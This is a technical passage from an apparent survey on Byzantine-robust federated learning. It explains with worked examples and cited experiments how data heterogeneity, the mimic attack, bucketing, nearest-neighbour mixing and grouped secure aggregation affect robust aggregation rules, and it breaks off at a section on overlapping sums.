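Larger batches and momentum reduce the random noise in honest updates but not heterogeneity, which is the variance ζ² (or G²) among the gradients that honest clients would each compute on all their own data.

As an example, suppose eight hospitals train a model with one weight, w. Six treat mostly adults, and w = 0 fits their data best. The other two treat mostly children, and w = 2 fits their data best. If each hospital's loss is half the squared distance from its own best value, the first six hospitals send the gradient w and the other two send w − 2. The average gradient is w − 0.5, so training with plain averaging converges to w = 0.5. The variance of the gradients across hospitals is 0.75 at every w.

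### Failure without an attacker

The server receives six copies of w and two of w − 2, and their coordinate-wise median is w. Training therefore converges to 0, as it would if the children's hospitals had never joined. Krum and the geometric median give the same result.

The excluded group can be almost half of the clients. In an example by Karimireddy and colleagues, there are 2n + 1 honest clients, with n holding one of the values −1 and +1 and n + 1 holding the other. The mean is near 0, but the one extra client tips Krum and both medians to −1 or +1, as the single attacker among 1,000 honest clients did earlier. These rules are designed to find a typical client's value, and no client here holds a value near the mean.

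Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with no malicious clients. They give the number of clients as 20 in one place and 24 in another. They made each digit about half as common as the one before, then sorted the examples by digit and divided them equally among the clients. As a result, about half the clients held only the most common digit.

| Rule | Clients with similar data | Clients with different digits |
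|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% |

The two most common digits made up about 75% of the test images, and the three most common about 88%. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that Krum and the medians had learned only those two or three. The list of settings suggests that the digits were equally common in the first column, so the drop may come from the imbalance as well as the split. The model could still learn the task, since it did so with the plain average.

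Centred clipping did well, but clipping may have contributed little to this result. The radius was 10, and if nearly all the updates were shorter than that, the rule was in effect a plain average.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, tested the two sources of disagreement separately, again on MNIST and without an attack. When 17 clients had similar data but computed each gradient from a single example, momentum brought the robust rules close to the plain average. When the clients had very different data and used batches of 64, the robust rules stayed noticeably behind the plain average, and momentum made almost no difference.

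Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In the earlier example, eight clients send 0 and two send 1, so a rule built to tolerate two malicious clients has to return 0. If all ten are honest, the right answer is 0.2, and the squared error is 0.04, which is 1/4 of the variance of 0.16. Ruan and colleagues cite the general result from Yang and colleagues (2025) that, even without an attack, the squared error of a rule built to tolerate f malicious clients out of n can reach at least f/(n − f) times the variance.

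### The mimic attack

An attacker can create this kind of imbalance even when the data are balanced. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed, all malicious clients send exact copies of the same honest client's update. The server cannot filter out the copies by their content, because an honest client sent the same vector.

To choose the target, the attackers watch the honest updates for about one pass over the data. They find the direction in which these updates vary most and copy the client furthest along it. Secure aggregation would prevent this by hiding other clients' updates, but attackers could probably get a similar effect by training normally on the same unusual data.

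In the test, 20 honest clients held data in which all digits were equally common, and five malicious clients copied one of the honest clients. Training was shorter than in the test without attackers, so even the plain average reached only about 93% accuracy.

| Rule | Clients with similar data | Clients with different digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% |
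| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Centred clipping | 93.16% | 91.53% |

Under the plain average, copying one client's update raises its share of the result from 5% to 24%, but the other 19 clients still supply 76%. Copying harms Krum most because Krum selects an update with close neighbours. The copied update has five neighbours at distance zero, while updates from honest clients with other digits are far from it and often from one another.

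Attackers can exploit this without exact copying. In another test with 20 clients, a few malicious ones trained on flipped labels, and Krum selected their updates almost every time. The plain average scored well, but it is still not safe against very large updates.

### Why some error must remain

The mimic attack works because the server cannot tell a malicious client from an honest one with unusual data. Karimireddy and colleagues turn this into a proof that no training method can remove the error completely. The argument has four premises:

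1. Honest clients may hold unusual data, up to the limit ζ².
2. Malicious clients can send exactly what honest clients with unusual data would send.
3. The server has no information about the clients except what they send.
4. The server wants the model that is best for the honest clients, so the right answer depends on who is honest.

In the hospital example, if all eight hospitals are honest, the best weight is 0.5. If the two children's hospitals are attackers sending invented gradients, the best weight for the other six is 0. The server receives the same messages in every round in both cases, so any method ends at the same weight.

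The best compromise is 0.25. The honest clients' average gradient there is 0.25 in size whichever case is true, and its square is 0.0625. Any other weight does worse in one of the cases. In general, the proof shows that the squared gradient must be at least

δζ²/4

in one of the two cases. With δ = 1/4 and ζ² = 1, this gives 0.0625. Random choices by the server don't help, and neither do more rounds or larger batches, because the messages remain identical.

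The third premise is the easiest to challenge in practice. A server with its own trustworthy data set could test whether the children's hospitals' updates improve predictions for children. Ruan and colleagues note, however, that such a data set is often unavailable, and collecting one may defeat the purpose of federated learning.

### How close a robust rule can get

*Fixing by Mixing*, by Allouah and colleagues, proves that under robust rules the squared gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that vanishes as training continues. If κ is proportional to δ, as it is for the trimmed mean when malicious clients are well under half of the total, the remaining error has the same form as the lower bound, so no other rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

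That factor may be large. With two malicious clients out of eight, the trimmed mean's proven κ is 4.5. For G² = 1, the guarantee allows a squared gradient of 18, nearly 300 times the lower bound.

Krum and the medians do not reach the optimal form on their own, because their κ doesn't fall towards zero with δ. Allouah and colleagues correct this with nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying the rule, the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself. This reduces the variance among the updates the rule receives, but the server must compare every pair of updates. Wang and colleagues cite a condition under which mixing provably helps, δ < κ/(8 + 9κ). No rule can meet it once a ninth of the clients are malicious.

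### When the differences grow with the gradient

Both bounds assume that a single number limits the variance at every setting of the weights. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption can fail even for least-squares regression, one of the simplest learning tasks. In the paper's example, one client's gradient is w and the other's is always 0, so the variance is w²/4, which has no upper limit.

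They therefore let the variance grow with the average honest gradient ∇f:

average over honest i of ‖∇f_i − ∇f‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇f‖²

Under this condition, no method can guarantee a limited error once the malicious fraction reaches

1/(2 + B²)

For B = 0 this is the familiar one half, but for B² = 2 it is only a quarter.

The proof gives one group of f clients a steep loss around one point, another group of f an equally steep loss around a second point, and all the others nearly flat losses. One steep group is malicious, and the server doesn't know which. The clients with flat losses have almost no influence on where the honest optimum lies, so the server has to choose between two groups of equal size, even though most clients are honest.

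Allouah and colleagues tested whether rules fail this early in practice by training a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit. Between one and nine malicious clients sent reversed gradients. Krum, both medians and the trimmed mean all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, even though the server used nearest-neighbour mixing. This fits the theory, but testing four rules under one attack cannot show that every method would fail.

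Another of their tests, with seven honest clients and three malicious ones, was more encouraging. Each honest client held a single, different data point, yet the trimmed mean with mixing still learned a least-squares model under four attacks, including the mimic attack.

With a robust rule and full gradients, the remaining error is at most κG²/(1 − κB²) if κB² is below 1. Ruan and colleagues prove that the form of this bound cannot be improved, with or without momentum, if κ is all that is known about the rule. Their proof constructs a rule that always errs in the harmful direction by the largest amount κ permits, so a particular rule with the same κ may do better.

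### Can one model fit everyone?

The lower bound disappears if G = 0. The honest gradients may then still differ during training, but they must all be zero at the optimum. This happens if one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. A robust rule has to return the honest value when all honest clients agree, so the attackers lose their influence as training approaches the optimum.

With a single weight, the hospitals cannot all get their best value. With one weight for adults and another for children, they can, provided the input includes the patient's age. Large neural networks often have enough weights to fit all their training data, a property called overparameterisation. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training then converges to zero error if

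B² < 1/(60cδ)

where c is a constant in the rule's guarantee. For c = 1 and 10% malicious clients, B² must be below 1/6. The breakdown formula 1/(2 + B²) rules out success only from B² = 8, so the proof covers a small part of the range in which success might be possible.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the premise by widening a digit classifier. B² fell as the network grew, and larger networks reached a lower training loss with malicious clients present. This supports the direction of the effect, but handwritten digits are a favourable case because people rarely disagree about which digit an image shows.

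Adding weights to the model does not help when clients want different answers to the same input. Two phone users may type the same three words but different fourth words. A model given only those three words cannot predict both fourth words with certainty, so the two users' gradients still disagree at the optimum. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) avoids part of this conflict by giving each client its own part of the model and aggregating only a shared part.

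A perfect fit on the training data also does not guarantee a perfect fit on new data, and a real training run may stop long before the honest gradients agree. The theorem does not rule out backdoors either. A model with enough capacity to fit every client's data may also be able to fit the attacker's, and a backdoor need not raise the honest clients' loss.

### Newer rules for different data

Several recent rules try to preserve more of the variation among honest updates. PRODIGY, the rule by Ergisi and colleagues that gives near-identical updates a low score, averages many updates because one honest gradient cannot represent the rest when clients' data differ. It still removes the f lowest-scoring clients in every round, even if none are malicious.

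Wang and colleagues replace centred clipping with a rule that ignores distant updates. They prove that the rule's remaining error is proportional to δG², which is the best possible form, but this result depends on a well-chosen radius.

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, object that robust methods usually remove suspects and then give everyone else an equal say. If the removed clients held many examples of one label, the remaining data under-represent it. Their method, FedLAW, learns the clients' weights together with the model:

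minimise Σᵢ wᵢ · fᵢ(θ)

Here θ is the model and fᵢ is client i's loss. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, none may exceed a set cap, and only a set number may be above zero. In each round, the server makes a trial update, collects every client's loss and gradient at the new model, and adjusts the weights before making the final update. Each round therefore takes two exchanges with the clients instead of one.

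Parsa and colleagues report better accuracy than existing rules under five attacks on two data sets, especially when clients' data differ greatly and many clients are malicious. But other things being equal, the objective shifts weight towards clients with a low loss, and so away from honest clients whose data are hard to fit. Malicious clients can also report any loss they like.

### Who bears the cost

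When a rule discards an unusual honest client's update, that client still uses computing time and bandwidth, and it receives a model that has learned little or nothing from its data. The same model is then used for other people like those in that data, who in the hospital example are children, including those treated at the six other hospitals.

Overall accuracy can hide this. In the MNIST test without attackers, overall accuracy was still 80%, but a client holding only one of the rare digits would have received a model that was wrong on nearly all of that client's images. Measuring accuracy separately for each digit or client would reveal the problem.

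The size of the difference may not matter. Suppose two of ten clients are malicious, seven honest hospitals send 0, and the eighth sends some other number. However small that number is, it lies about 2.6 standard deviations from the honest average. In the rule by Wang and colleagues, the ideal radius for this malicious fraction is 2 standard deviations around that average, so the rule ignores the eighth hospital.

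Attackers can even choose which honest client is excluded. If f malicious clients (two or more) copy one honest client's update, PRODIGY's score for near-identical neighbours is zero for all f + 1 of them, so the honest client loses its influence along with the copies.

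## Bucketing: averaging random sets before the robust rule

Krum and the medians exclude the two children's hospitals because no single hospital's update resembles the average of all eight. In bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed together with the mimic attack, the server averages small random sets of updates, then applies one of these robust rules to the averages.

### The algorithm

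In each round, the server takes the n updates and a bucket size s, and does the following:

1. It puts the updates in a new random order.
2. It cuts the list into buckets of s updates each. If s does not divide n, the last bucket is smaller.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
4. It applies Krum, a median or another robust rule to the bucket averages.

Suppose the server randomly sorts the eight hospitals into four pairs and averages the gradients in each pair. Six hospitals send the gradient w and the two children's hospitals send w − 2. In six shuffles out of seven, the children's hospitals are in different pairs. The four averages are w, w, w − 1 and w − 1, and their median is w − 0.5, which equals the average gradient. In one shuffle out of seven, the children's hospitals share a pair, and the median is w, as it was without bucketing. Over many rounds the median averages w − 3/7,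 so training settles near w = 0.43, compared with 0 for the median alone and 0.5 for the plain average.

This works because the server shuffles again in every round. With fixed pairs, an unlucky draw would exclude the children's hospitals throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues cite the reshuffling as the difference between bucketing and BASGD, Yang and Li's 2021 method for asynchronous training. BASGD also averages updates in groups, but reassigns clients only after a timer runs out.

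Allouah and colleagues compare bucketing to the median-of-means estimator, an older statistical technique for estimating the mean of data that contain extreme values. It splits the sample into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Averaging brings the typical group's value close to the mean, and the median discards the few averages that extreme values have distorted.

In the earlier example, where half of 1,000 honest clients sent −1 and half sent 1, one malicious client moved the median from 0 to 1. If the server instead randomly divides the 1,001 clients into 11 buckets of 91, the average of a bucket with only honest clients is typically within about 0.1 of zero. The median of the 11 averages is then usually within about 0.05 of zero, whatever the malicious client sends.

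### What the server gains and what it pays

Karimireddy and colleagues state the trade in a lemma. Let ρ² limit the expected squared distance between two honest updates, and call a bucket contaminated if it contains at least one malicious client. Then:

- the expected average of an uncontaminated bucket equals the average of all honest updates;
- the expected squared distance between two uncontaminated buckets is at most ρ²/s;
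- the contaminated share of the buckets is at most sδ.

The distance shrinks because the average of s random draws has 1/s of the variance of a single draw. The mean squared distance among the eight hospitals is 12/7 between two updates and 6/7 between the averages of two pairs.

One malicious client is enough to ruin a bucket, because the bucket's value is a plain average and the client can set it to anything. Each malicious client can ruin only one bucket, but there are 1/s as many buckets as clients, so the contaminated share can grow by up to a factor of s.

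The theory chooses the bucket size from the largest malicious fraction that the robust rule can withstand, δmax:

s = ⌊δmax/δ⌋

With this choice, the contaminated share stays within the rule's limit, and the squared distance between honest buckets falls to about δρ²/δmax. A rule whose squared error is a fixed multiple of that distance therefore ends up with an error proportional to δρ². Karimireddy and colleagues prove this for three rules:

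| Rule applied to the buckets | Largest malicious fraction δmax | Expected squared error, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | below 1/4 | δρ² |
| Geometric median | below 1/2 | δρ² |
| Coordinate-wise median | below 1/2 | dδρ² |

With bucketing, the error of these rules falls to zero as the malicious fraction δ does, which doesn't happen without it. If δ is zero, the server can put everyone in one bucket and recover the plain average. Bucketing requires a good upper limit on δ but not the value of ρ², which centred clipping needs to set its radius.

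Two of the restrictions in the table come from the proofs. The factor d, the number of entries in an update, would make the coordinate-wise median's guarantee useless for a large model. Karimireddy and colleagues suspected that it was an artefact of how they measured the noise, and the κ bound that Allouah and colleagues later proved for this rule does not contain it. Krum's limit is 1/4 because the lemma covers a bucket fixed in advance, but Krum picks its bucket after comparing them all, so it may pick an unusually distant one. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the original analysis of Krum did not account for this difficulty. Allouah and colleagues' bound for Krum holds up to one half.

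### Twenty-five clients, five of them malicious

At a malicious fraction of 20%, there is little room for bucketing.

| Bucket size s | Number of buckets | Most that five attackers can contaminate | Squared distance between full honest buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 (20%) | ρ² |
| 2 | 13 | 5 (38%) | ρ²/2 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 (56%) | ρ²/3 |

With pairs, at least eight of the 13 buckets are always honest. With buckets of three, the attackers hold the majority whenever all five land in different buckets. The chance of this follows from counting the places the attackers can occupy in the shuffled list. There are 53,130 ways to choose five places out of 25. The list forms eight buckets of three and one bucket with a single client, so the attackers can land in five different buckets in two ways:

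- All five are in buckets of three. There are 56 ways to choose the buckets and 3⁵ = 243 ways to choose a place in each, which makes 13,608.
- One is in the single-client bucket and four are in buckets of three. There are 70 ways to choose the four buckets and 3⁴ = 81 ways to choose the places, which makes 5,670.

The total is 19,278, about 36% of all placements. In a 600-round training run, the attackers would control the median in about 218 rounds, and one such round can wreck the model.

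The formula for s gives a bucket size of 2 for the two medians and 1 for Krum, so Krum gets no bucketing. In general, buckets of two or more are safe only if fewer than a quarter of the clients are malicious.

Even buckets of two do not improve the worst-case guarantee here. The κ bound given earlier for the medians is 7.1 for five malicious clients out of 25, but 28.4 for five contaminated buckets out of 13. Averaging in pairs halves the variance, so the bound becomes 14.2 times the original variance, compared with 7.1 times without bucketing. With five malicious clients out of 250, buckets of ten lower the bound from 4.2 to 0.7 by the same calculation. These figures are rough because they ignore the small distance between the average of the honest buckets and the average of all honest clients, but they suggest that bucketing helps most when attackers are rare.

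### Results with pairs

Karimireddy and colleagues repeated their two handwritten-digit tests with s = 2. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three runs, when clients hold different digits.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, pairs | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75% | 98.74% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
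| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

In the test without attackers, about half the clients held only the most common digit, which was enough to decide the median. After random pairing, only about a quarter of the pairs consisted of two such clients, and the models also learned most of the rarer digits.

Pairing also breaks up the block of identical vectors that the mimic attack creates. Five copies and the original make six identical updates out of 25, but on average only 0.6 pairs per round contain two of them. With pairing, the geometric median comes within two points of the plain average. Krum gains 16 points but still fails, probably because it outputs the average of a single pair. With 20 honest clients and ten digits, each honest client holds about half of one digit's examples, so a pair covers only a small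 part of the task. Krum's theorem also doesn't apply to this test, because its conditions rule out pairs at this malicious fraction.

In the earlier test, Krum without bucketing almost always selected clients with flipped labels. Buckets of two spread its choices more evenly over the clients, and buckets of three spread them more evenly still.

A broader experiment used 25 clients holding different digits, five of them malicious, and tested five attacks: reversed gradients, flipped labels, the mimic attack, inner-product manipulation and "a little is enough". Pairing improved almost every rule under all the attacks. Against the last two, momentum alone was not enough, but combining it with pairing worked much better. In another test, with 53 clients and centred clipping, larger buckets sped up training, though pairs did nearly as well and still worked when close to a quarter of the clients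 were malicious.

These results are reported only as curves, and two of the attacks were mild. The inner-product attackers sent −0.1 times the honest average, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, even a plain average can handle. The "a little is enough" attackers shifted each entry by only about 0.25 standard deviations, the value the original attack prescribes for five attackers among 25. Neither attack was tuned against bucketing. An attacker who knows that the server will average its update with an honest one can send a larger deviation, because the averaging shrinks it before the robust rule is applied.

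Karimireddy and colleagues recommended centred clipping for practical use, and the geometric median with bucketing and momentum where a good clipping radius is hard to find. Later tests showed clipping failing against very large updates, which makes the second combination more interesting.

### Convergence with momentum

Bucketing and momentum reduce different kinds of disagreement. Momentum reduces the noise σ² from random batches, while bucketing averages across clients and so reduces the effect of the heterogeneity ζ². For a rule with squared error at most cδρ², Karimireddy and colleagues prove that over T rounds the average squared gradient is at most a constant times

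cδζ² + σ · √((L·F₀/T) · (cδ + 1/n)) + L·F₀/T

where F₀ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and L, as before, limits how fast the gradient changes.

The second and third terms vanish as training continues. The first term is zero without malicious clients, and the rate then matches that of ordinary training, where adding clients reduces noise. With malicious clients, the first term remains and has the same form as the lower bound for any method, δζ²/4. But the full proof gives it a constant of 60c, which makes it 240c times the lower bound.

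### The objection: some shuffles don't help

Allouah and colleagues object that the lemma holds only on average over the shuffles. For any given shuffle and bucket size, some sets of honest updates keep their full variance after bucketing, as happens when the clients in each bucket all send the same vector. Among the eight hospitals, this happens in one round out of seven, when the two children's hospitals share a pair. The variance of the four averages is then 0.75, the same as that of the original updates, while in the other rounds it is 0.25.

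In such a round, the honest inputs differ as much as they would without bucketing, and a larger share of the inputs is malicious. Attackers can't predict the shuffle if the server draws it after receiving the updates, but they don't need to, since they can attack in every round and do most of their damage in rounds like this. Allouah and colleagues also note that the shuffle adds randomness beyond that of the data. Clients that compute gradients on all their data remove the noise from random batches but not the randomness of the shuffle.

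The harm from a bad round depends on the bucket size s. If s leaves most buckets honest, the error is bounded and later rounds can partly correct it. Otherwise, a bad round can ruin the model.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues propose nearest-neighbour mixing as an alternative to bucketing. It is deterministic because it replaces each update xᵢ with the average of its n − f nearest updates, rather than averaging random sets.

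Mixing limits the attackers' influence because an honest client's neighbourhood and the set of all honest clients both have n − f members. At most f malicious updates can therefore enter the neighbourhood, displacing at most f honest ones. Each intruder must also lie at least as close to xᵢ as the updates it displaced, so it cannot pull the average far. Allouah and colleagues prove that the variance of the mixed honest updates, plus the squared shift in their average, is at most 8f/(n − f) times the original honest variance. This holds in every round. A rule with robustness coefficient κ then has, after mixing, a coefficient of at most

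κ′ = (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1)

The guarantee, like that of bucketing, improves only when few clients are malicious. The bound for the geometric median falls from 4.2 to 0.84 when two of 100 clients are malicious, but rises from 8.3 to 23 when four of 17 are.

Mixing doesn't always represent unusual clients better than pairing does. If the server for the eight honest hospitals allows for one malicious client, mixing replaces each hospital's update with an average of seven updates. The six adult hospitals then have w − 2/7 and the two children's hospitals have w − 4/7. The median is w − 2/7, so training converges to 2/7, or about 0.29. Pairing, which can also withstand one malicious client among eight, ends near 0.43, closer to the correct 0.5.

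Mixing also takes more computation than bucketing. Like Krum, it takes on the order of d·n² operations. With 1,000 clients, that means computing 499,500 distances between vectors that may have millions of entries. Bucketing needs only one pass over the updates, and it reduces the computation Krum needs afterward. Grouping 25 clients in pairs, for example, cuts the number of distances from 300 to 78.

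### Which works better under attack

Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods on the handwritten-digit test described earlier, with four of the 17 clients malicious. They tuned the strength of two of the five attacks, "a little is enough" and inner-product manipulation. The table shows each combination's accuracy under its most damaging attack, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
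|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Mixing gives clearly higher accuracy in every row, although its proven bound gets worse at this malicious fraction. Accuracy without attackers was 98%, so even the best combination lost almost 20 points. The figures somewhat overstate every method's performance because they record the highest accuracy reached during training.

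For the geometric median, the choice depends on the attack:

| Attack on the geometric median | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little is enough | 92% | 40% | 81% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 66% | 45% | 75% |
| Flipped labels | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Reversed signs | 58% | 91% | 86% |
| Mimic | 97% | 98% | 97% |

Bucketing was best against three of the five attacks but much worse than no preparation against the two tuned ones. One likely reason is the number of contaminated buckets. Pairing 17 clients makes nine buckets, and in about two thirds of shuffles the four attackers contaminate four of them, so they need very little more to control the result.

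On the harder CIFAR-10 images, with two malicious clients out of 17 and moderately different data across clients, bucketing with either median fell to about 10% accuracy under the "a little is enough" attack, while mixing did far better. When the malicious clients flipped labels, both methods worked, and mixing learned faster. Allouah and colleagues also measured how far each rule's output was from the honest clients' average in each round, relative to the spread among honest clients. This error was consistently lower and steadier with mixing.

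The CIFAR-10 comparison may be somewhat unfair to bucketing. The median and the trimmed mean gave identical results on the buckets, which suggests that there were only five or six buckets and that the bucket size s was at least three. The two attackers could then have contaminated a third or more of the buckets. With buckets of two, which Karimireddy and colleagues found sufficient, they could have contaminated at most two of nine.

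Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on handwritten digits with 20 clients. Half of the data was spread evenly and half was sorted by digit, and the attackers sent reversed vectors longer than the honest updates. The standard rules withstood at least six malicious clients without bucketing, but with it they failed once there were more than four. This matches the calculation for pairs, since five attackers can contaminate half of ten buckets. With mixing, accuracy stayed high even with nine malicious clients.

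Mixing failed when the clients' data differed too much. With six malicious clients, it helped most rules when no more than 60% of the data was sorted by digit, but those rules failed above 80%. Wang and colleagues explain that when honest updates lie far apart, an honest client's nearest neighbours are more likely to include malicious ones. Their own rule, which ignores distant updates, did best in this comparison without any preparation. They designed both the rule and the test, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

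### Few clients

Bucketing offers little protection in a small consortium. Benjamin and colleagues, who designed the weighted sign vote FedSECA for such consortia, warn that every bucket may contain a malicious vector. They add that averaging weakens a malicious update but does not remove its direction, which can still overpower that of the honest updates.

With five hospitals, two of them malicious, pairing produces two buckets of two and one bucket of one. The attackers land in different buckets in eight out of ten shuffles and then control two of the three buckets. Without bucketing, the coordinate-wise median would be taken over five updates, a majority of them honest. With one malicious hospital among ten, pairing is safe because at most one of the five buckets is contaminated.

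### Sums are enough

Despite its weaknesses under attack, bucketing has an advantage over mixing because its robust rule uses only the bucket averages, which the server can calculate from one sum per bucket. Secure aggregation could supply these sums while hiding the individual updates, provided the buckets are drawn before the clients mask their updates. Mixing needs the distance between every pair of updates, which the server can't calculate from bucket sums.

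## Secure sums over small groups, with a robust rule across the groups

Bucketing needs only one sum per bucket, so a server can run secure aggregation inside each bucket and apply the robust rule to the results. Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*, propose a training method of this kind, called SHARE. In each round:

1. The server divides the clients at random into groups of equal size.
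2. The clients in each group agree on masks among themselves and send masked updates.
3. The server adds up each group's messages and obtains the group's average.
4. It applies a median, a trimmed mean, Krum or another robust rule to the group averages.

Suppose twelve clients form four groups of three. Eleven clients send 1, and one malicious client sends −59. The group averages are 1, 1, 1 and −19, and their median is 1. The server never sees the −59 and cannot tell which of the three clients in the last group sent it. The two honest clients in that group also lose their influence for the round.

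### How large a group can be

As with buckets, one malicious client is enough to contaminate a group. If a fraction δ of a large population is malicious, a random group of g clients contains no malicious member with probability (1 − δ)^g. The expected share of contaminated groups is therefore

1 − (1 − δ)^g

| Group size g | 1% malicious | 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 41.0% |
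| 7 | 6.8% | 52.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 87.8% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.5% |
| 69 | 50.0% | 99.9% |

A rule that only compares its inputs with one another, such as the median, the trimmed mean or Krum, fails once half of them are malicious. Here the inputs are group sums, and a sum counts as malicious if its group contains at least one malicious client. The expected share of malicious sums passes one half at a group size of g = 69 if 1% of clients are malicious and at g = 7 if 10% are. In general, it does so at roughly g = 0.69/δ, where δ is the fraction of clients that are malicious.

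The safe size is smaller, because the share of contaminated groups varies from draw to draw. With 10 malicious clients among 1,000 and groups of 50, about 8 of the 20 groups are contaminated on average, but in about 7% of draws the malicious clients all land in different groups and contaminate exactly half. To keep the contaminated groups below half even in this worst case, g must be below 1/(2δ). That allows groups of up to 49 clients when 1% of clients are malicious, and only 4 when 10% are. Velicheti and colleagues use the same worst case, so they count a rule that withstands q₀ bad inputs among individual updates as withstanding q₀/g malicious clients in groups of g.

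Within these limits, larger groups also make the honest averages more alike, by the same factor s that Karimireddy and colleagues derived for buckets.

### Tests with groups of three

In the main test of SHARE, 60 clients with similar data trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and 12 of them used flipped labels. With groups of three, training worked under both the trimmed mean and Krum. As the groups grew, accuracy fell and training began to diverge.

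Velicheti and colleagues attribute the success to their trimmed mean removing two thirds of its inputs, or 40 out of 60, since 40 divided by the group size of three is more than the 12 malicious clients. This overstates the rule's tolerance, because a trimmed mean drops inputs from both ends and cannot withstand a bad majority. In groups of three, 12 malicious clients contaminate about half of the 20 groups on average. Training probably succeeded because flipped labels are a mild attack and two honest updates often diluted each malicious one. The tests of these two rules against a stronger attack, in which malicious clients sent the reverse of their average update at up to ten times its length, used only 3 malicious clients out of 60.

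A third rule, Zeno++, did better. The server computes a gradient on its own data and scores each group average by how well it agrees with that gradient, with a penalty for length. Since the rule doesn't compare the groups with one another, it can work even if most of them are contaminated. When attackers flipped labels, it matched the accuracy of attack-free training at every group size tested. It also withstood reversed updates ten times the normal length in a language task based on 60 speaking roles from Shakespeare, where the plain average failed. But in the CIFAR-10 tests, the server held a sample of 5% of the training data with every label equally common, which a real server often cannot get.

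### What a small sum reveals

A sum over ten clients hides each client's update less well than a sum over a thousand. If the server of a keyboard app can tell from the sum that someone typed a certain word, that person is one of ten clients instead of one of a thousand. Small groups also make it easier for colluding clients to isolate a victim's update. In a group of g, the other g − 1 members can do this by subtracting their own updates from the group's sum, if they obtain it from the server. In the SHARE test with 12 malicious clients out of 60, both of an honest client's partners are malicious in about 4% of draws.

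Differential privacy also requires more noise, because the server sees each group's sum separately and each sum must carry the full amount. With 1,000 clients in 100 groups, the noise in the overall total has ten times the standard deviation that a single sum over all clients would need.

Elkordy and Avestimehr (2020), in *HeteroSAg*, warn that a small group's average gives the server material for gradient inversion, and for testing whether a particular example was in the group's data. They designed their protocol mainly so that clients with slow connections could round their updates more coarsely, but it also hides most of each group's sum. Every client cuts its update into as many segments as there are groups, and the groups combine differently for each segment. With five groups, the server sees these sums:

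| Segment | Sum over two groups | Sum over two groups | Sum over one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 4 and 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | 3 and 4 | 1 |

For each segment, the server converts the three sums to averages and takes their coordinate-wise median. It sees any single group's sum for only a fifth of the entries. With G groups, the server can isolate the average of any set of groups for at most 1/G of the entries if G is odd, and 2/G if G is even.

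This measure counts visible entries, which is a poor guide to how much an attacker could learn from them. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) cites work that reconstructed one client's data from a small part of its model. A small visible fraction can therefore be revealing, although an average over several clients is harder to invert. The server also sees the remaining entries, summed over two groups.

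The extra mixing reduces robustness because a malicious client now contaminates a sum over two groups. With G groups, the median withstands at most ⌈G/4⌉ − 1 malicious clients, where the brackets mean rounding up. Elkordy and Avestimehr tested this limit with 300 clients in 75 groups of four and 18 malicious clients in 18 different groups. For each segment, the server then obtains 38 sums, of which up to 18 (47%) are contaminated. With ordinary groups of four, 18 of the 75 sums (24%) would be contaminated.

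Accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack, while the plain average did very badly. The malicious clients sent large random numbers, reversed updates scaled to five times their length, or updates trained on altered labels and scaled to 30 times their length. A median easily discards such extreme values. The tests did not include attacks that keep malicious updates within the spread of honest ones, such as "a little is enough".

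Small groups are also vulnerable to dropouts. If each of g clients drops out with probability p, exactly one remains with probability

g · (1 − p) · p^(g−1)

At a dropout rate of 10%, the chance that a group shrinks to a single client is less than one in a million for groups of eight. For the groups of four in the test it is 0.36%, so this would happen to at least one of the 75 groups in about 24% of rounds. HeteroSAg would then expose one of the 75 segments of that client's update. In SHARE, the server can remove the masks only if more than half of a group's members help, so a group with a single survivor produces no sum.

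### Overlapping sums

Suppose four clients hold 12, 30, 7 and 5, and the server pairs them in three different ways:

| Pairing | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 with 30, 7 with 5 | 42 | 12 |
| 12 with 7, 30 with 5 | 19 | 35 |
| 12 with 5, 30 with 7 | 17 | 37 |

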